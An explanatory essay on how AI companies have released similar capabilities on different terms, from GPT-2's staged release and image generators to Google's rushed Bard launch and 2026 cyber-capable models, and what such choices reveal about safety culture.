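# When rival AI companies release the same dangerous capability differently, and what this shows about their safety cultures

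## Release decisions and what they might reveal about a company

A release decision is a company's choice of who may use an AI model, in what form, when and under what conditions. In April 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI made very different release decisions. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks, and gave roughly 50 organisations access to it, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later OpenAI, which also had a model for this kind of work, announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was opening its access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams.

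AI companies have released similar capabilities on different terms several times since 2019, including text generators, image generators, chatbots, voice cloning and help with biological weapons. Each time, an observer could infer the values of the people who set the terms. The obvious inference here is that Anthropic takes safety more seriously. Whether this inference holds depends on what the terms were, what an organisation's values amount to in practice, and what else differed between the two companies.

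### From withholding to open weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the publicly known generative systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own servers, available through an API (a channel through which other people's programs send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger and colleagues, likewise rejects the choice between "open" and "closed" as a false dichotomy. For dangerous capabilities the options that matter most are these:

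| Release option | Who can use the model | What the company can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The developer's own staff, sometimes only one team | Everything, since the model never left |
| Partner-only release | A short list of organisations that the company picks | Any partner's access |
| Tiered access | Everyone, for a guarded version; users who pass identity or purpose checks, for less restricted ones | Any user's access or tier |
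| General release | Anyone who signs up or pays | Single accounts, or the whole service |
| Staged release | A growing public: smaller or weaker versions come first, the full version later | The stages still to come, and any version that stays on the company's servers |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Nothing |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. That is why the last row differs in kind from the rest. While a model stays on the company's servers, the company can watch how people use it, slow them down or cut them off. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses in its survey of the field. Solaiman points out that once the weights are public, misuse is hard to track and users can remove the content filters.

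Even the reversible options are only partly reversible, because a company can close an account but cannot undo what the user has already done with the model. Solaiman adds that customers share passwords and screens, and that plans fail. For example, Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Restriction has drawbacks too, because it concentrates power in the few companies that can build such systems and leaves outside researchers with less to examine. The most open releases in Solaiman's data came from small groups founded on a principle of openness, so publishing weights can come from a belief about who should control the technology and is not by itself a sign of carelessness. A company also doesn't have to treat all its models alike. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving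 cyber defenders an advantage, recommends promoting access where the risk is low, managing it as the risk grows, and denying it by default for the most dangerous capabilities.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes the release option in an estimate of harm. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. It subtracts the harm expected without AI and adds up the results. An exposure factor then scales AI-enabled harm to the release option. The factor is 1 for a public API, lower for gated access, and possibly above 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model, remove its safety training and build it into automated tools. For cyberattacks with a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the paper calculates that effective exposure would have to fall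 to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below a billion dollars a year. That figure deserves little trust, since the researchers chose most of the inputs themselves for illustration. The structure of the estimate is more useful, because it shows how the same model can be unacceptable as open weights and tolerable when only vetted partners have access. Whether it is tolerable depends on how often identity checks let the wrong person in and how often users evade monitoring, and outsiders would need audit access to measure either rate.

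### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Most leading developers have written down in advance how they will handle such models. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which safeguards a model needs before release, depending on its capabilities. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, monitoring and account checks. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these rules as if-then commitments, under which a company takes the listed steps if tests show that a model has reached the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, and that many of the measures are voluntary.

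The frameworks are more alike in outline than in content. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. According to METR's count, as reported by Anterola and colleagues, nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting a release.

AI companies word their cyberattack thresholds very differently. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on consequences. A model reaches it by giving enough uplift, meaning improvement in a person's chance of causing harm compared with the tools already available, to add expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching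 Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold. It described the danger in an earlier version of its framework but put off the decision, then dropped the category in the February 2026 version, though it still tests for the ability.

OpenAI had classed GPT-5.4 as "High" for cyber capability, which required safeguards, and it released the model broadly because it judged its safeguards sufficient. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although no cyber threshold in its framework obliged it to. A reader who knew only the two companies' frameworks would probably have expected the reverse of these April decisions. Written rules set some conditions for a release but leave a good deal to the judgment of the people who apply them.

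### What "safety culture" means

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The term came into wide use before people agreed on its meaning, and in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which establish that "as an overriding priority" nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". In other industries, safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals.

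The advisory group knew that safety culture, as it had defined it, can't be observed directly, so it proposed using visible signs to "test what is underlying". It also predicted that every operator who read a description of good practice would say "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long list of questions. The more pointed ones concern conflicts between safety and output. How often do production requirements interfere with scheduled training? Do reward systems take safety performance into account? When safety considerations delay the start-up of a plant, do managers use the delay to show that safety comes first? At an AI company, the closest equivalent to that delay is roughly a postponed launch.

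Edgar Schein, a theorist of organisational culture, gives a reason to distrust the more easily observed signs of a company's culture. He distinguishes three levels of culture, which the National Academies describe in a study of aviation safety. Artifacts are what a visitor can see, from the dress code to how people get ahead. Espoused beliefs and values include mission statements, written policies and public statements. The deepest level is the shared assumptions that members have learned from dealing with real difficulties and now take for granted. In these terms, a safety framework and a blog post explaining a launch are both espoused values.

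The National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter on the offshore oil industry, reports that employees watch how managers choose when production and safety compete. If safety gives way whenever the schedule is tight, they conclude that it ranks low, whatever the written policy is. Outsiders can try to judge an AI company by its releases in the same way, but they see only a handful of launches, while staff see hundreds of small choices. The chapter also characterises safety culture as what people do "when no one is watching", and launches are closely watched. An organisation does not always have a single safety culture, because departments and professions differ. Senior executives, who also decide on launches, consistently rate their organisation's safety culture higher than middle managers and front-line workers do.

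*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents of twelve AI companies and gave eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. Because the scores are based on written commitments, they show that companies rarely write about risk culture, not that they lack one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors also examine whether an organisation actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. Some scholars doubt that managers can change culture at will, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns AI developers against treating its elements as tools with predictable effects on risk.

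Outsiders can still look for choices that require a company to give something up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied AI companies' releases of language models as "costly signals": statements or actions that would make the sender lose money, reputation or political standing if it backed down or broke its promise. The losses can come at the start or over time. Withholding a finished model causes losses over time, because the company gives up sales for as long as the restriction lasts. CSET cautions that such signals are noisy and sometimes unintended. The company may also be giving up less than it appears to. If it lacks the computing capacity to serve a model to everyone, it loses little by offering it to only fifty customers.

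### Six explanations for a difference

At least six factors can lead two companies to release similar models on different terms. Each implies different predictions, which the following sections check against each case. A later section quantifies how strongly release decisions support conclusions about a company's safety culture.

1. The capabilities were not equal. In that case independent tests should rank the restricted model higher, and its maker should release weaker models freely. There is some sign of this in April 2026. In the results that Anterola and colleagues collect from a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed six runs out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a newer model than the one in its announcement, completed two.

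2. One company had working safeguards and the other did not. The restriction should then end when the safeguards pass their tests, whatever rivals are doing, and the company with the wider release should be able to produce test results. OpenAI stated in April that its safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models. Anthropic stated in June that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for general access to abilities like those of Mythos. Both can be right, since they were talking about models of different strength. This explanation can also turn the obvious reading upside down: safeguards take work, and a company that did the work early can afford a wider release than one that neglected it.

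3. Their commercial positions differed. The company with less revenue at stake, or too few chips to serve the public, should restrict more, and should relax once capacity arrives or a rival begins to take its customers. If publicity is the motive, the restriction should come with a good deal of noise. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* observes that selective access lets both companies keep dangerous abilities from attackers and still earn money from them as they consider stock-market listings. An analysis from Fudan University treats Anthropic's restriction as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position, while Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) sees in it, with reservations, the responsible disclosure that security researchers have long asked for. The facts of April fit both accounts. Only what the company did later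 can separate them.

4. They judged the risk differently. Two equally careful companies can disagree about whether a tool helps attackers or defenders more, and about how soon others will have it. The second question affects marginal risk, the harm that one more release adds, given what others have already released. If this is the explanation, the companies' stated reasons should conflict on matters of fact, each should act on its forecast with other models as well, and the gap should narrow as evidence comes in. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which makes a head start for the most important defenders valuable and short. OpenAI put more weight on the defenders whom a short list leaves out: its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), that nobody should be "picking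 winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

5. A government pressed one of them. The timing should then follow official requests, and the terms should change when the government changes its mind. OpenAI's limited release of its GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026 reportedly came at the request of the US government, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Restraint of that sort is evidence about Washington more than about OpenAI.

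6. Their safety cultures differed. This explanation predicts the most, so it is the hardest to confirm. The same company should be the more cautious one across different capabilities and over several years. It should stay cautious when that costs it sales and after a competitor has launched, and its internal record should show delayed launches and staff whose objections changed something. One restricted launch meets few of these conditions. Culture also works partly through the other explanations, because it affects how much a company spends on safeguards and how seriously it takes an unwelcome forecast. Finding that safeguards account for a difference therefore leaves open why one company had them and the other did not.

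## GPT-2, 2019: a staged release while others replicated the model

The earliest case began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and declined to publish most of it. A language model writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text and repeating. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, the usual measure of a model's size. It could continue an opening sentence or two for a page in the same style, better than any earlier model. It was also unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), getting a good sample took a few tries, only about half the samples were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

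OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake content, and send spam. So it published a small version and a technical paper, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It hoped that fewer groups could publish such a model at first, which would give the field time to discuss what to do about the next one.

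### Four sizes in nine months

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February, it released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and promised only to discuss its release strategy again after six months. In May it announced a plan for a staged release and added a version with 355 million parameters. It released a version with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (Its early posts gave slightly lower counts for the first three.) OpenAI could not take back weights it had published, so it controlled only the next release. In the licence, it asked people to use GPT-2 "responsibly" but did not define the word. Shevlane, whose doctoral thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on interviews with OpenAI staff and other researchers, knows of no attempt to enforce the licence.

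The interviews reveal motives that were only implicit in the announcement. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered generating fake news about Theresa May on a laptop in an airport and being startled at how good the model had become. Colleagues had warned against releasing it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Cameron also called the decision symbolic, arguing that researchers would not be ready when it mattered if they did not start changing their publication habits while the whole thing still looked like a joke.

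Competition also gave OpenAI a reason to announce a restricted release, though one might expect a rival's approaching launch to weaken the case for restraint. In January 2019 Google researchers wrote in a blog post that a related system of theirs might one day generate realistic long articles. Cameron and others expected Google to publish in the ordinary way, and they wanted to set the terms of the discussion first.

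### What OpenAI found between the stages

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI watched forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns, built detectors for machine-written text, and, after long legal negotiations, gave four research institutions access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and those at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its output.

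At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave the model the opening of a New York Times article, had it write continuations and picked the most readable ones. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found the results credible, compared with 83% for real articles. Picking by hand shows a model at its best, so they ran a second survey using an automatic pipeline. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 on a ten-point credibility scale, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away.

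The credibility score rose only slightly in the last step, from 6.72 to 6.91, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what people could already download. This argument from marginal risk is reasonable but incomplete. The larger increase had come in August, before OpenAI published these scores, and OpenAI had written in its August announcement that the evidence on credibility made it more cautious. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can greatly increase the total risk without any single release looking dangerous.

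Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and showed that the resulting models could write fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's own monitoring found people who talked about misusing GPT-2, but no working tools and few plans. Most of these people understood little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had drawn some of the interest the company was monitoring. They also concede that the monitoring was weakest for the groups that mattered most, governments and organised criminals, because these groups do not make their plans in public forums.

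Detection went less well. A simple statistical detector could tell GPT-2's writing from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. A better detector, which OpenAI built from another language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95%, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9%. A platform that ran a detector with a 5% error rate over a million genuine posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. OpenAI released the full model in November without having solved detection, mainly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and the last step up in size looked small.

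### What other developers did with similar models

Other groups were building such models during the same months, and each had to decide whether to follow OpenAI.

| 2019 | OpenAI publishes | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Hugging Face and the makers of Grover hold back their largest models |
| June | | A student in Munich announces a copy of GPT-2, then withholds it |
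| August | 774 million | Two Brown University graduates publish OpenGPT-2 (1.5 billion); AI21 Labs publishes only a 345-million version of its text generator; Nvidia trains a model with 8.3 billion |
| September | | Salesforce publishes CTRL (1.63 billion); Grover's makers publish their largest model (1.5 billion) |
| October | | Google publishes T5 (11 billion) |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had built a chatbot on GPT-2. It published its ethical reasoning along with the demonstration but did not release the large version. AI21 Labs, a start-up, said its 345-million-parameter model was equivalent in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. AI21 seems to have limited its release to the size others had already published. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released the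 full-size model.

Grover is the most instructive of these cases. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built it at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, to study machine-written propaganda (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). A user supplies a headline, a date and the name of a publication, and Grover writes the article. Its largest version was the same size as the full GPT-2. Paid raters gave human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's rewrites of it 2.42. The team published its code and the smaller models, and gave the largest only to researchers who applied.

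Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, did not share OpenAI's view of the danger, although the release terms made his team look similarly cautious. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers argued that such models were still too clumsy to do significant damage. Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, so he thought serious propagandists could afford to train something larger and did not need its weights. He also argued that defenders needed a strong generator to study, and by July the team had shared the largest model with more than 30 research groups. Zellers told Shevlane that he had not published it for everyone because doing so might "rub people the wrong way". He vetted applicants by searching for their names online. In September the team published the largest model too, reasoning that several other large models were already public.

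In June, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2, with about 200 hours of work and free computing from Google. He planned to publish the copy on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. An hour's conversation with OpenAI did not persuade him. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris thought GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless, but argued that it was important for researchers to learn to respect each other's safety concerns before someone built a truly dangerous model. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* recounts how this argument persuaded Leahy to withhold the copy. This was a small sacrifice, since Leahy admitted in an *Addendum* that his model performed far worse than the original, and he doubted that it was even as dangerous as the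 smallest GPT-2.

Replicators stopped holding back on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they started from Grover's published code and changed the training objective to match GPT-2's. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They then removed Wikipedia (because many tests draw on it), pages in other languages, near-duplicates and very short documents. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided free. On most test sets, the copy predicted text about as well as the original. Miles Brundage of OpenAI's policy team told WIRED that the published figures suggested the copy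 was slightly weaker.

Gokaslan and Cohen reasoned that a delay protects people only if the model is hard to copy. They were students with no experience of language modelling and had copied it, so they concluded that a great many others could too. They also found support in OpenAI's August report, where OpenAI had described the 774-million model as roughly as good as the full one at writing fake news, which meant that a copy of the full model could not add much danger. In November OpenAI justified its last release in nearly the same way. The two had tried to tell OpenAI beforehand, but they wrote to the lead author of the GPT-2 paper, who did not answer, while OpenAI's policy team was monitoring a different address. A conversation might have changed nothing, although OpenAI's contact with Leahy had at least made him reconsider.

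Two larger companies, Nvidia and Salesforce, built models bigger than GPT-2 before November. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter model, which is similar to GPT-2 but more than five times as large. Nvidia published the training code but not the weights. Its business interests explain this choice at least as well as caution does, since the code encourages people to train models on Nvidia's chips, while finished weights would let them skip the training. Salesforce did publish its model's weights, and *CTRL* (2019) describes the model as the largest language model released to the public at that time. The company had put CTRL through an outside ethics review and tried out a process from the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body that was drafting publication norms with OpenAI's help. Salesforce's release shows that a developer could take the new norms seriously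 and still decide to publish at once.

### The replication objection

None of this changed OpenAI's timetable. It published the full model in November, more than two months after OpenGPT-2, when the delay was hardly protecting anyone. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but said it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

Critics were sceptical from the start. Within a day of the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers were mostly hostile, believing that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention. Shevlane explains that this suspicion was hard to dispel because a laboratory that calls its model dangerously new is also claiming credit for a breakthrough. EFF, a digital-rights group, left open whether withholding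 the model was right, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He reasoned that large language models were the best tools available for detecting text written by such models.

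He was largely right about replication. Solaiman and colleagues accept that secrecy could not work once OpenAI had described the model, since motivated people could rebuild it. Still, not all the groups that could copy GPT-2 rushed to publish. Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could download something comparable, and he calls the staged release a partial success. The delay would have hindered only people without the skill or money to train a model themselves, the same people OpenAI's monitoring had found discussing misuse without making progress.

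The evidence on countermeasures is more mixed. Grover recognised its own articles with 92% accuracy, while the best other detectors managed 73%, which supports Cohen. But OpenAI found that RoBERTa, which is not built to generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of the same capacity did. Detectors also need many examples to learn from, and OpenAI had released about 250,000 samples from each model size under each of two settings in May. Without the weights, though, outsiders could not study an opponent who trains the full model further on his own material. OpenAI tried this with Amazon reviews, using the original GPT-2 as the detector, and accuracy fell to 76%, from between 83% and 85% on ordinary GPT-2 text. Only OpenAI and its few partners could study that problem with the full model until August, so the objection holds there.

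OpenAI's defenders answered that the real purpose was to set a precedent. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little for a model so easy to copy but might serve as an example for later projects. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, praised the intention but questioned the publicity.

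Almost no outcome could count against this defence, because even a harmless model can be called a good one to practise on. Such practice can also do harm, since people who have heard one alarm about a harmless model may discount the next. In the defence's favour, Leahy gave up his release solely for the sake of the precedent.

OpenAI's conduct in autumn 2019 is better evidence of its values than the February announcement, because the announcement brought publicity, while continuing to withhold the full model after OpenGPT-2 appeared brought mostly criticism. But OpenAI had no product built on GPT-2, so it had no sales to lose by waiting while other people's models circulated.

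GPT-2 did not cause the harm that OpenAI feared. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark, by then at Anthropic, likened such forecasts to a trader's bet that has the right idea but the wrong timing. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. The episode is still a standard comparison for new warnings, including Anthropic's 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview.

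### GPT-3 and its open copies

OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with its next model. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights and from June let outside users reach the model through an API. Shevlane regards this as the most radical break with the scientific habit of publishing everything, and as the arrangement that gave the laboratory most responsibility for what people did with its model. The API gave OpenAI a control over misuse that it had lacked with GPT-2, and also let it charge for access. The cautious choice had earned OpenAI nothing with GPT-2. Because caution and commercial interest both favoured keeping GPT-3's weights private, that decision is weaker evidence of which mattered more to OpenAI.

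Other developers again set out to make open versions, partly in protest. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had co-founded, published GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, in February 2022. In May, Meta shared OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, with researchers. BigScience, an international research collaboration, published BLOOM later that year. Meta's researchers complained that restricted access kept outsiders from studying why large models produce biased or toxic text. BigScience wanted universities and small companies to be able to work with the kind of model that only a few rich laboratories controlled. Both arguments were similar to what Zellers and Cohen had said about GPT-2.

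The main change was that copying took longer. A public copy of GPT-2 appeared after six months, while a model of GPT-3's size took two years to reach researchers outside the company that built it. There is little sign that OpenAI's example caused the longer wait, since all three groups openly rejected it. Cost explains more, because GPT-3 took millions of dollars' worth of computing to train, compared with about $50,000 for OpenGPT-2. OpenAI had also published neither the training code nor the data. The GPT-3 paper did describe the model's training settings, and EleutherAI based its own on them because it could not afford to search for better ones.

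## Image generators and chatbots, 2022: cautious companies after a rival's launch

Researchers outside OpenAI waited two years for a model of GPT-3's size, but less than five months for an image generator comparable to DALL-E 2. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022, and by the end of August anyone could download the weights of Stable Diffusion, a similar model. Google had a third such model, Imagen, but did not release it. All three use diffusion, a process that starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture that fits the description remains.

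When OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Google and Anthropic already had chatbots that the general public could not use. Both companies released one within four months. Cautious companies thus widened access to both image generators and chatbots after a rival's launch, but it is hard to establish that they did so because of the launch.

### Three image generators on three sets of terms

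OpenAI first gave DALL-E 2 to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. In May, according to *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (OpenAI, 2022), it began to admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. On 20 July it started inviting a million more people and charging $15 for 115 requests beyond a free monthly allowance. Under the content rules described in *DALL·E now available in beta* (OpenAI, 2022), users could not upload realistic faces, request pictures of celebrities or politicians, or make violent, adult or political images. OpenAI had also removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and it used software and staff to watch for misuse.

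Google announced Imagen in May but did not release its code or a public demonstration. Imagen encodes a text description with T5, a language model Google had published in 2019, then draws a 64-by-64-pixel picture and enlarges it in two steps to 1,024 by 1,024. Google Research's *Imagen* reports scores of 7.27 for Imagen and 10.39 for DALL-E 2 on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, where lower is better. Human raters also preferred Imagen's pictures in side-by-side comparisons. The Conversation pointed out that these claims were hard for outsiders to evaluate because Google had not released the model.

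Google Research decided not to release Imagen for public use "without further safeguards in place", and it gave unusually detailed reasons. It warned that people might misuse the model. Part of the training data came from LAION-400M, a collection of web images and captions that includes pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at drawing people than other subjects, which is as much a product weakness as a danger to the public.

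Stability AI, a start-up, had much the same problem with its data but chose to release its model. It trained Stable Diffusion on pictures from a larger LAION collection. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 people had tested the model, and it could run on a home computer with a good graphics card. Researchers could apply for the weights in early August, and on 22 August the company published them for everyone. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards. A licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and a classifier removed unwanted pictures, with settings that users could easily change. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model had none of DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures.

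Stability AI presented the release as a way to make image generation available to billions of people. It also ran a hosted service, DreamStudio, and was preparing an API, so giving the weights away could bring in customers.

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew held OpenAI partly responsible, arguing that its publication of DALL-E 2 had led to open copies and that Stable Diffusion made it almost effortless to produce sexual images of specific people for blackmail or harassment. They have a point, since Stability AI credited insights from both DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen. Google had also published its method while withholding the model. But Stable Diffusion built mainly on earlier research by its project leaders, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser. An open image generator would probably have appeared without OpenAI's paper, though perhaps later.

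### Why OpenAI ended its waiting list

On 28 September, 37 days after the public release of Stable Diffusion, OpenAI let anyone sign up for DALL-E 2. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company said that it had learned from real use and improved its safety systems, with filters that were better at rejecting sexual and violent content and new ways of detecting misuse. It did not mention competitors or give figures for how often the filters failed. *OpenAI Ends DALL-E Text-to-Image Waiting List* (2022) reported that the company had also begun to let users upload and edit faces, again citing better safety software.

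OpenAI had been widening access to DALL-E 2 since May, and it had started inviting its million users a month before the public release of Stable Diffusion. By late September 1.5 million people were using DALL-E 2, so the end of the waiting list was a late step in an existing expansion and may not have been a response to Stable Diffusion, although the timing suggests it was. VentureBeat mentioned the announcement alongside the launches of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, another image generator, which had opened to the public in mid-July. *OpenAI removes the waitlist for DALL-E 2, allowing anyone to sign up*, a press report, attributed OpenAI's slow pace to an attempt to avoid the kind of controversy that surrounded Stable Diffusion.

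Documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its leaders were watching Stability AI closely. On 1 October, three days after the waiting list ended, the chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on home computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He added that the release would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money (Willison, 2026). The email shows that weakening competitors can be another motive for publishing weights. OpenAI did not release another open-weight language model until 2025.

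Messages from the same year, published in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, show some disagreement at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, worried that the company was not going "far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, a senior executive, wanted to reach as many developers as possible and keep OpenAI's lead. But when Stability AI was about to publish a similar model, she objected to getting something out within a couple of weeks "at any cost" in response.

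None of these messages mentions the DALL-E waiting list. They make it more plausible that Stability AI affected OpenAI's timing, but the need for revenue could have had the same effect. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, who are not neutral, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion of investment, and negotiations over that investment began in the summer of 2022. That target would have given OpenAI a reason to seek more paying users even without a rival. Stable Diffusion may have brought the opening of DALL-E forward by some weeks, but the evidence doesn't establish that it caused the opening.

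### Google before and after ChatGPT

The evidence about Google is much better, because reporters obtained internal documents. Google's chatbot LaMDA had become famous in the summer of 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, wrongly claimed that it was sentient. The New York Times reporters Grant and Metz judged that it could rival ChatGPT, but Google had offered it to only a small number of people.

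OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, later testified that Altman had not told the board beforehand. At a meeting in December, Google employees asked whether their company had missed an opportunity. According to Slashdot's summary of CNBC's report, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that wrong information carried more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Gizmodo reported that executives did not plan to rush their models out.

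Google's management was already changing course. It declared a "code red", and a council of senior executives met to review new AI products less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Chief executive Sundar Pichai upended the work of numerous groups. Grant and Metz reported that Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products.

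In January 2023 The New York Times described a slide presentation of Google's plans. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. It would prioritize accuracy and safety in the search chatbot but set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. The presentation also included a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in releasing AI.

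Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it on 21 March to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list. One employee who had tested it called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based on 18 current and former workers. In February an employee had written to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Google's AI governance lead then overruled a risk evaluation which had found that Bard could cause harm and was not ready, according to Digital Trends, which cites the same report. Google replied that responsible AI remained a priority and that it was still investing in the teams that work on it, as reported in HotHardware's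 *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar And Worse Than Useless*.

Eighteen people are a tiny part of Google's staff, and those who talk to reporters tend to be the unhappy ones. The slides are stronger evidence because they set out the company's own plans. Together, the interviews and slides describe a launch that went ahead despite reviewers' objections, which is the kind of situation the nuclear safety advisers had in mind when they asked what managers do if safety would delay a plant's start-up.

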